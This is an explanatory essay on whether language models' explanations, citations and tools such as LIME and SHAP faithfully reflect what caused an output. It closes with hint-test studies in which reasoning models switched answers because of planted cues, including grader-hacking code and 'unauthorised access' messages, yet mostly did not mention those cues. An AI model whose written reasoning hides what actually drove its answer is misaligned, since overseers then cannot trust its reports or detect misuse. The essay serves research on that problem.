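# Whether a model's explanation reflects its actual reasoning and data sources

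## What a model's explanation claims and how it can be wrong

An explanation of a language model's output is an account of why the model produced it. Many language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write out reasoning before they answer, give reasons when a user asks for them and link to documents, and their developers publish descriptions of the training data. Each of these accounts is a claim about what caused the output. Checking whether an answer is right does not show whether the explanation is true, because a model can explain a right answer falsely or a wrong answer correctly. For example, a model that misreads a table can still report exactly how it read the table.

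Much research depends on such explanations being true. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify 1,000 papers on written reasoning from April 2024 to June 2025. In 217 of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical ones, the main method or a safety argument relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's actual computation. These counts are estimates, since a language model classified the papers from excerpts.

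### How a model produces an answer and an explanation

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it by having it repeatedly predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In use, the network takes in text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

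A model's answer can draw on information in the prompt and information stored in the model's weights during training. The prompt includes the user's question, instructions from the company that runs the product, and any documents that a search tool has fetched. If a user asks for the height of a mountain and the prompt contains an encyclopedia page about it, the model may copy the figure from the page or produce it from its weights, and the answer will be the same.

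A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer. When a user asks "why?", the software appends the question to the conversation and the network goes on predicting tokens. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that this procedure never consults a record of how the network computed the answer, and that asking for the answer and reasons in a single prompt does not help. He gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, and got the reply that they were real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar concludes that a model's explanation cannot reflect the mechanism behind its answer. This conclusion holds only if, as he assumes, the model has no access to information about its own processing. Experiments are needed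 to determine how far that assumption is true, but even without them we can say that the procedure does not guarantee a true explanation.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) responds to this criticism by pointing out that people also explain themselves in terms of the content of their thinking, without seeing the mechanism behind it. This comparison is relevant to what counts as an explanation, but it isn't evidence that a particular reason given by a person or a model is the real one.

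Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, can influence a model's answer, unlike reasons given afterwards, because it is part of the text from which the network computes the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write at length before answering, but these models run the same next-token loop as other language models. Putting the reasoning before the answer makes it possible, but not certain, that the reasoning helps cause the answer.

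### The kinds of explanation

Some explanations are about the reasons for an answer, some are about the documents in the prompt, and some are about the training data.

| Explanation | Subject of the claim | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning before the answer | Reasons | The steps led to the answer |
| The summary of that reasoning which many products show instead | Reasons | The steps led to the answer, and the summary keeps to them |
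| Reasons that the model gives afterwards | Reasons | Those reasons were at work when the model produced the answer |
| Output of a separate tool, such as scores for each input word | Reasons | The high-scoring parts influenced the answer |
| Citation | Supplied documents | The document supports the statement and helped to cause it |
| The developer's training-data summary | Training data | The description matches the data that went into training |

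*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes systems that answer first and then explain, systems that explain first and derive the answer from the explanation, and systems that learn to produce the two together. A reason that the model writes after the answer cannot have caused the answer, though it may still describe the cause correctly. A product's summary of written reasoning can introduce further error, because the summary may not match the reasoning, which itself may not match the model's computation.

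A reader can open a cited document and check whether it supports the statement, which is called citation correctness. This check doesn't show whether the document had any part in producing the statement. Citations look like the safest kind of explanation because readers can check them this way, and Sarkar counts them as true explanations because they rest on a source outside the model. The training-data summary differs from the other kinds because it describes the model as a whole and doesn't give a cause for any single answer.

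### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to stop confusing two terms from earlier work, "faithful" and "plausible". An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, so it can have either property without the other.

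Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model rejects an applicant because of her postcode. It would have approved the loan if only her postcode had been different, but a higher income would not have changed the decision. If the bank tells her that her income was too low and she finds this convincing, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If the bank tells her that she was rejected because her application arrived on a Tuesday, the explanation is neither plausible nor faithful. If the bank names the postcode, the explanation is faithful, but its plausibility depends on who hears it. A credit analyst who knows that lenders' records link some districts to missed payments will find it convincing, while the applicant, who has a good salary and has never missed a payment, might find it absurd.

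Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that language models tend to give explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Training on human writing teaches models to imitate it, including how people justify themselves. Developers then train the models further on ratings from human judges, who prefer answers that read coherently. Neither stage, as they describe it, compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer.

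Human judgement cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation, so a person's rating can only measure how plausible the explanation seems. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights had no connection with the model's reasoning.

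In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues propose valuing self-explanations, a model's own accounts in words, for what people can do with them. In their medical example, the model sets out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and the doctor decides. Faithfulness seems hardly to matter here, because the doctor can check the arguments against the patient. But they also want self-explanations to be used in audits of automated decisions, where faithfulness is essential. A good argument about income doesn't help an auditor find out whether a bank's model used postcodes. They acknowledge this, writing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

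### Leaving out a cause and naming a false one

An unfaithful explanation can omit something that influenced the answer or name something that did not. The bank's statement about income does both, because it omits the postcode and names income, which made no difference. A letter stating only that the application "did not meet our criteria" would omit the postcode without naming a false cause. If the letter gave both postcode and income as reasons, it would omit nothing but still name a false cause.

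*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses two error rates to measure self-attribution, in which a model lists the pieces of supplied information its answer depended on. The experimenters determine whether each piece influenced the answer. The omission rate is the share of influential pieces that the model leaves out, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential pieces that it lists. Balanced accuracy is one minus the mean of the two rates. For example, if four of ten pieces influenced the answer, and the model lists three of those four and three of the other six, the omission rate is 25%, the false-attribution rate is 50%, and balanced accuracy is 62.5%. A model that always writes "none" would have a false-attribution rate of 0%, an omission rate of 100%, and a balanced accuracy of 50%, so either rate alone is of little use.

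Researchers disagree about whether omission alone makes an explanation unfaithful. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for written reasoning. Its steps must be causally relevant, so replacing a step with its negation should change the answer. The conclusion must also causally depend on the reasoning. They illustrate a failure with a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm and whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model might copy 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Finally, the reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, and sound, following correct rules of inference.

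Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, because a faithful account of a bad inference has to include the bad inference. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. Soundness is better used to judge the reasoning itself than to judge whether an account of it is true.

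Their position on completeness is less severe than their paper's title. They do not require written reasoning to describe every internal computation. They distinguish reasoning that is "actively misleading", because it presents a decision process the model did not use, from reasoning that leaves out a shortcut and is "lossy, not false". Zaman and Srivastava (2025) take this distinction further in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A network spreads its computation over many parts at once, so any account of it in sentences must compress and select. They argue that a missing cause may therefore show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that it is unfaithful. Much of their case concerns hint tests, in which an experimenter plants a cue to the answer and checks whether the model mentions it.

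Omitting a reason and giving a false one are different faults, and a test that counts only omissions cannot distinguish them. But an omission can mislead as much as a false reason, because people assume that a list of reasons contains the main ones. If the bank's model had weighed income a little and the postcode heavily, a letter that named only income would mislead the applicant even though it contained no false statement.

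### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so every test of faithfulness relies on indirect evidence of those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind the tests in use by 2020. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for language models.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. But different reasoning can produce the same predictions. In a city where rich and poor districts have different postcodes, a model that uses income and a model that uses postcodes could refuse exactly the same people. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model can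 give different outputs, and different self-explanations, when it receives the same prompt twice. When outputs vary in this way, a match or mismatch between two single outputs is poor evidence about reasoning.

This objection counts against tests that run each prompt once, and those who raise it advise against treating single runs as definitive. A tester can run the prompt a hundred times and compare how often each answer appears. Some of the variation is also not evidence about the network's reasoning, because the software makes its random pick after the network has computed the probabilities. Long written reasoning is harder to deal with because an early random token can change all the later text. Two runs can then reach their answers by different steps, and an explanation of one may be false of the other.

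The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation fails this standard if it changes completely when a tester slightly rewords the question but the answer stays the same. For language models, it is hard to say which inputs are similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues collect findings that spacing, capital letters and punctuation can alter a model's output, so two prompts that a person would call identical may not be alike for the model. Even asking for an explanation changes the prompt and can change the answer.

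The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tools that score each word of the input depend on this assumption, and so do tests that delete words and check how the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a model may ignore the input and answer from its weights, since models have continued to classify a text's sentiment after experimenters removed every word that carried sentiment. They also observe that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, the explanation may have been false. Deleting words can't by itself settle which reading is right, because it doesn't show whether the model was answering from its weights from the start or only did so once the words were gone.

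### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

With assumptions this demanding, it is easy to find a case where any given method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers kept finding such cases and calling methods "not faithful", which taught nobody which methods to use. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information. There are more possible courses of reasoning than short explanations, so some explanations must cover several courses of reasoning and fit some of them badly. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method might work well on models that judge film reviews and poorly on models that answer questions.

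The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the scale measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of scoring methods, lists several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. One removes the highest-scoring parts of the input and records how far the prediction drops, while another keeps only those parts and records the same thing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly uses several criteria for written reasoning, namely sufficiency, completeness and necessity. Reasoning can accompany an answer without causing it, or it can help cause the answer but omit something in the prompt that mattered. A figure such as "80% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test. Counting the causes an explanation names doesn't give a degree of faithfulness either, because an explanation that names nine minor influences and omits the decisive one is worse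 than one that names only the decisive one.

### The removal test and overdetermination

Most of the tests in this field are variants of the removal test, in which researchers remove one piece of input or data, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the output changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea to David Hume and to the philosopher David Lewis, who defined causal dependence in 1973. By his definition, an event E depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. The test works for the applicant who was refused a loan because of their postcode, since the model approves the loan when the postcode is changed but still refuses it when only the income is changed.

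A finer version records a change in probability instead of a change of answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one for a model that answers a question X with a set C of supplied passages. The score of passage cᵢ is the drop in the log-probability of the answer Y when that passage goes:

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

The method separates the prompt's contribution from that of the weights by setting negative scores to zero and dividing each score by the total. With k passages, a passage counts as support from the prompt if its share is at least 1/k. For the other passages, the method credits mainly the weights. If no removal lowers the probability, it credits everything to the weights.

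The removal test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. This happens, for example, if the model refuses anyone with a high-risk postcode or a record of missed payments, and a second applicant has both.

| High-risk postcode | Missed payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Refuse |
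| No | No | Approve |

The applicant is in the top row. A tester who removes the postcode moves to the second row, sees another refusal and concludes that the postcode did not matter. A tester who removes the missed payments moves to the third row and concludes the same about them. Together, their conclusions imply that nothing in the file caused the refusal, which is absurd. Lewis saw this problem, and Mueller reports that Lewis later called this kind of dependence sufficient but not necessary for causation. Mueller argues that researchers who switch off single parts of a neural network will systematically miss causes that have a backup.

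Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often a fact appears in more than one place in a long document. In one of their examples, a survey figure of 92% appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In a test sample of questions about long PDFs, 19.5% concerned a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. Claude, a language model, did the annotation. Two people rechecked 60 questions, half of them from a second set. They confirmed most of the copies Claude had found and found a few it had missed, so the true share may be higher.

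They then took questions that four models had answered correctly and hid the fact at its marked location. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they hid every copy they knew of, only 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, the ordinary removal test would have missed that the answer depended on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions for each model, but a comparison supports the result. When the fact appeared in only one place, hiding it there left at most a third of the answers correct.

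Removing all the copies together fixes the test if the tester knows where they are. Fixing it is much harder when the second cause is of another kind, such as something in the weights that the tester cannot delete. The tester can instead keep one input and remove the rest. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of models that read text and images, credits every input that reproduces the full answer by itself. For the second applicant, this rule correctly credits both the postcode and the missed payments. But if the model refused only applicants with both, neither would reproduce the refusal alone, and the rule would wrongly credit neither.

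Even combined, these tests do not identify the model's source when a fact appears more than once. Yuan and colleagues stress that hiding every copy can show that an answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. If pages 7 and 34 both give a figure, hiding either page or both will not show where the model got it, or whether a citation to page 7 is faithful.

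## Explanations computed by a separate tool

Removing one input at a time misses causes when any one of several inputs would be enough to produce the output. Software can instead remove many combinations of inputs and use the results to score each input. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, do this. They run separately from the model and produce a post-hoc explanation, usually a list of words or facts with their scores. Researchers developed them before chatbots became common, mainly to explain classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". They can also score the words in a language model's prompt, but tracing an output to training examples takes other methods, such as influence functions.

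### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to match it near a single prediction. To explain how a classifier labelled an email, LIME makes many copies of the email, deletes a random selection of words from each and runs the classifier on all of them. It gives each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original x:

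weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then picks a small number of words and fits a linear formula, which consists of a constant plus a coefficient for each of those words that is present. It chooses the coefficients that minimise this sum over all the copies:

Σ weight(z) × (classifier's output for z − formula's output for z)²

A word's coefficient is its score.

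Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The explanation was implausible, but the training data supported it, and it showed that the classifier would probably fail on messages from other sources.

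Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aim only for an explanation that closely matches the model's behavior near one prediction, and even that can fail. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photo "retro", no patch explains the label, because the tone is everywhere. LIME's linear formula also fits badly where the output depends on combinations of words. LIME can measure the fit on its own samples, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that measurement.

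Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs can give different scores for the same prediction. Its inventors thought the weighting made it fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's scores, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists instability among LIME's limits.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

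Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the input features, such as income and postcode, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this input and a baseline output. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are known, the score of feature i is:

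φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only these scores have all three of these properties. The scores add up to the difference from the baseline. A feature that is missing from the input scores zero. A feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The proof determines which numbers to use if each feature gets a single number and the numbers must add up, but it does not show that one number per feature can describe how a model works.

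The applicant from the overdetermination example, who has both a high-risk postcode and missed payments, shows what can go wrong. Suppose one bank's model refuses only people with both risk factors (an AND rule), and another's refuses anyone with at least one (an OR rule). In the input, 1 means that a risk factor is present, and in the output, 1 means a refusal. The applicant's input is therefore (1,1), and the baseline is a person with neither risk factor, (0,0).

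| Marks present | Output of the AND rule | Output of the OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 1 |
| Missed payments only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the AND rule, the first mark to arrive adds 0 and the second adds 1. Under the OR rule, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each mark comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its score is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 under the AND rule and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 under the OR rule. SHAP therefore explains the two models' decisions identically, even though the models work differently.

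The difference matters to the applicant, because clearing the missed payments would reverse the first bank's refusal but not the second's. The ordinary removal test separates the two models, since removing one mark reverses only the first bank's refusal. SHAP avoids that test's absurd conclusion that nothing caused the second refusal, but its scores do not show whether either mark alone would have been enough.

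SHAP's scores also depend on how the software treats a missing feature, since most models cannot run if a feature such as income is left blank. The software fills in other people's values and averages the model's outputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using values from people who match the applicant on the known features, but they simplify the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), matching is difficult in practice, and SHAP software uses the simplified version by default.

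Suppose a model uses only a person's postcode, in a city where rich and poor people live in different districts. The original definition gives income some of the credit, because knowing someone's income changes their likely postcode, while the simplified version correctly gives it none. But if a model uses both income and postcode, the simplified version runs it on combinations that rarely occur, such as millionaires in the poorest district.

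An exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the features, which means 1,024 subsets for ten features and over a million for twenty. This is impossible for a prompt of 1,000 words, so SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

### Disagreement between tools

LIME and SHAP can score the same prediction differently even when both work correctly. If σ is small, LIME gives almost all the weight to the original input and the copies that lack one feature. For the applicant with two marks, it then gives each mark a score near 1 under the AND rule and near 0 under the OR rule, as the removal test does. SHAP gives each mark 0.5 under both rules. A user who sees only the scores cannot tell whether one tool is wrong or the two measure different things.

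*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered conflicting explanations in their day-to-day work. The paper called for metrics that could show which explanation to believe, but two metrics of faithfulness can rank the same two tools differently.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) reports that explanation tools often disagree about networks trained only for accuracy, and proposes training a network so that the tools agree about it. This training might produce a simpler network that is easier to explain. But agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two tools can miss the same thing, and it is weaker still when the network was trained to produce it.

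People can also deliberately manipulate the results of these tools, so a reassuring score is weak evidence when the model's owner has a reason to hide something.

### Tests on randomised networks

For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. Many tools compute it from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back toward the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

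Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the network was randomised, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, soon had no correlation with those in the original map.

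Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network trained this way does no better than guessing on new images, but Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird can easily assume that the network recognised one.

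*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the right object and passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier, found that the maps changed a great deal, and took this as a sign that they show what the model responds to. That conclusion is too strong, because passing shows only that a map depends on the weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random pattern of highlights would also pass.

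### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should stop relying on such tools where lives are at stake. A black box, in her sense, is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Her argument has three premises:

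1. An explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful.
2. High-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, require faithful explanations.
3. Interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes.

She concludes that people should use interpretable models for such decisions.

Rudin argues that an explanation which matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Even when an explanation agrees with the model, it can predict the outputs from the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS using race, and claimed that COMPAS depended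 on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race.

This reasoning works against explanations of a whole model but not against every narrower claim. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan" is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. The bank can confirm it by running the model again with that change, and it can be exactly true without describing the rest of the model. Rudin considers such explanations insufficient, partly because the smallest change that would help differs from person to person and partly because they ignore circumstances outside the database. These objections concern whether the explanations are useful, not whether they are true.

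Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, challenges the need for this kind of explanation. People expect a judge to give a justification that connects the facts to the law, not a report of her brain activity or stray thoughts, and Górski thinks a bank owes a rejected customer the same kind of justification. He adds that lawyers who saw the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP were unsure how to interpret it.

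A sound justification can still conceal the cause of a decision. Górski reports that Dutch authorities relied on opaque risk scores that contributed to discrimination against families claiming childcare benefits. A well-argued letter justifying the decision to each family would not have revealed the discrimination.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes partly from her own work. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. She also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with this model:

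- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that simple rules can match a complex network. For evidence of that, she relies on other studies of rearrest, in which standard and interpretable methods did about equally well.

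Rudin limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior offences. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin accepts that deep networks have big advantages with images, and says only that some forms of interpretability can be added there without losing accuracy. She also admits that interpretable models can take a lot of expertise and computing time to build.

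How far her argument applies to language models depends on what people use them for. A bank that uses a language model to approve loans based on income, debts and payment history could put the same facts in a table, so it should have to show that a short list of rules would do worse. No list of rules can draft a contract or answer arbitrary questions, so those uses have no interpretable alternative. Some tasks fall in between. For example, a language model could extract facts from a patient's notes for use in a readable scoring system, which would make only the decision interpretable, not the extraction.

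Rudin suggested banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter rule, which would require anyone deploying a black box to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, and predicts that this would nearly end the use of black boxes for such decisions. Rudin's milder suggestion was to require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

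### What EU law entitles people to know

European law instead gives people a right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be faithful. The main ruling on this question is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22).

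A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. The Vienna court that referred the case saw signs that this information was false. According to that information, CK had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led the phone company to turn her down.

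The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, though the Court doesn't use that term. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that she must be able to understand how the firm used them. The firm must explain any difference between the profile it described and the actual one.

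A company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the outset. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must show that information to the authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the applicant may see. A court can then compare the explanation with the company's records, but the ruling gives CK no way to check it.

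The right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Górski explains that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision, since a ruling of December 2023, if the lender relies heavily on it. A separate directive on consumer loans goes further and requires an explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, says that the 2025 judgment "arguably confirmed" the right, which legal scholars had long disputed.

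LIME or SHAP scores alone would probably not satisfy the Court. As the AND and OR rules show, two different procedures can receive the same scores. SHAP also misreports which data the model used if it credits income because income is correlated with postcode. The legal experts who examined SHAP's output for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) judged it incomplete. Its summary of the whole model said too little about the individual, and its account of the individual decision was too complex and left out information about the features that determined the result. The researchers concluded that combining both kinds of explanation would be better than using either alone, though SHAP might not be the best tool for explaining individual decisions. The methods they tested also gave people too little information to act on.

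*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) recommended counterfactual explanations as a way to explain decisions without disclosing the algorithm. The Court said that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. In *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, Palazzo (2025) reads this as naming the counterfactual method as a possible explanation, and discusses whether it is adequate.

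For the applicant with two marks, a counterfactual gives information that SHAP leaves out. The bank with the AND rule can tell her that clearing her missed payments would have been enough, and the bank with the OR rule can tell her that she would have needed to remove both marks. But the first bank's answer could be true without mentioning her postcode, and she would still not know that the model had used her address. A tool can calculate which changes would reverse a decision, but the list of data used has to come from the company's own records.

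The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. A bank that used a language model to decide on loans would owe its customers the same kind of explanation, and the model's own written reasons would satisfy that duty only if they matched what the model had done.

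## Influences that written reasoning leaves out

A bank that used a language model's written reasoning to explain a refusal would need to know whether the reasoning left out anything that influenced the decision, and it couldn't find that out from the reasoning alone. In a hint test, researchers add an influence to the prompt themselves, so they know what the reasoning should mention if the model uses it.

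### How the hint test works

A basic test on multiple-choice questions has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the cued option.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

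Here the tester reverses the removal test by adding one input and holding the rest fixed. Keeping only the switched answers avoids overdetermination, because if the model would have chosen C without the professor, its reasoning need not mention him. If a model answers 100 questions, switches to the cued option on 20 and mentions the cue in 6 of those 20, its mention rate is 30%.

Some of the 20 switches may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose that 5 of the answers would have moved to the cued option on a second attempt even without a cue. Then the cue caused only about 15 switches, and if all 6 mentions are among them, the mention rate is 40% rather than 30%. A test that doesn't correct for chance counts the other 5 switches as failures to mention the cue, even though the cue didn't cause them.

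### Early results with reordered examples

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their cues was an unstated pattern in the prompt. Prompts often begin with a few solved examples, and the researchers reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. They then gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 new questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

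The models often chose the letter that fit the pattern, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the models never mentioned the order of the options in their written reasoning. Instead, the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on this literature, describes the experiment as a test of a simple causal picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. The result counts against that picture if the cue changed the answer while the reasoning stayed much the same. But a cue can also change the reasoning without being mentioned in it, for example by leading the model to argue for a different option, and the mention rate doesn't distinguish the two cases.

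### Anthropic's test of reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by their employer, Anthropic, and R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unlike GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both are reasoning models. The researchers used six kinds of cue, which Young (2026) reused in *Lie to Me*.

| Kind of cue | How it suggests an answer |
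|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor recommends an option |
| Consistency | The model appears to have chosen an option earlier |
| Visual pattern | A mark, such as a black square, stands beside an option |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question include an answer |
| Grader hacking | The prompt contains code that appears to grade the answer |
| Unethical information | A message says the model has gained unauthorised access and gives the answer |

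Some cues pointed to the right answer and some to a wrong one. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, when the models had used a cue, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For cues like the one about unauthorised access, Claude's rate rose to 41% and R1's fell to 19%. So neither model's average predicts how often it will mention the influences an overseer would most want to know about.

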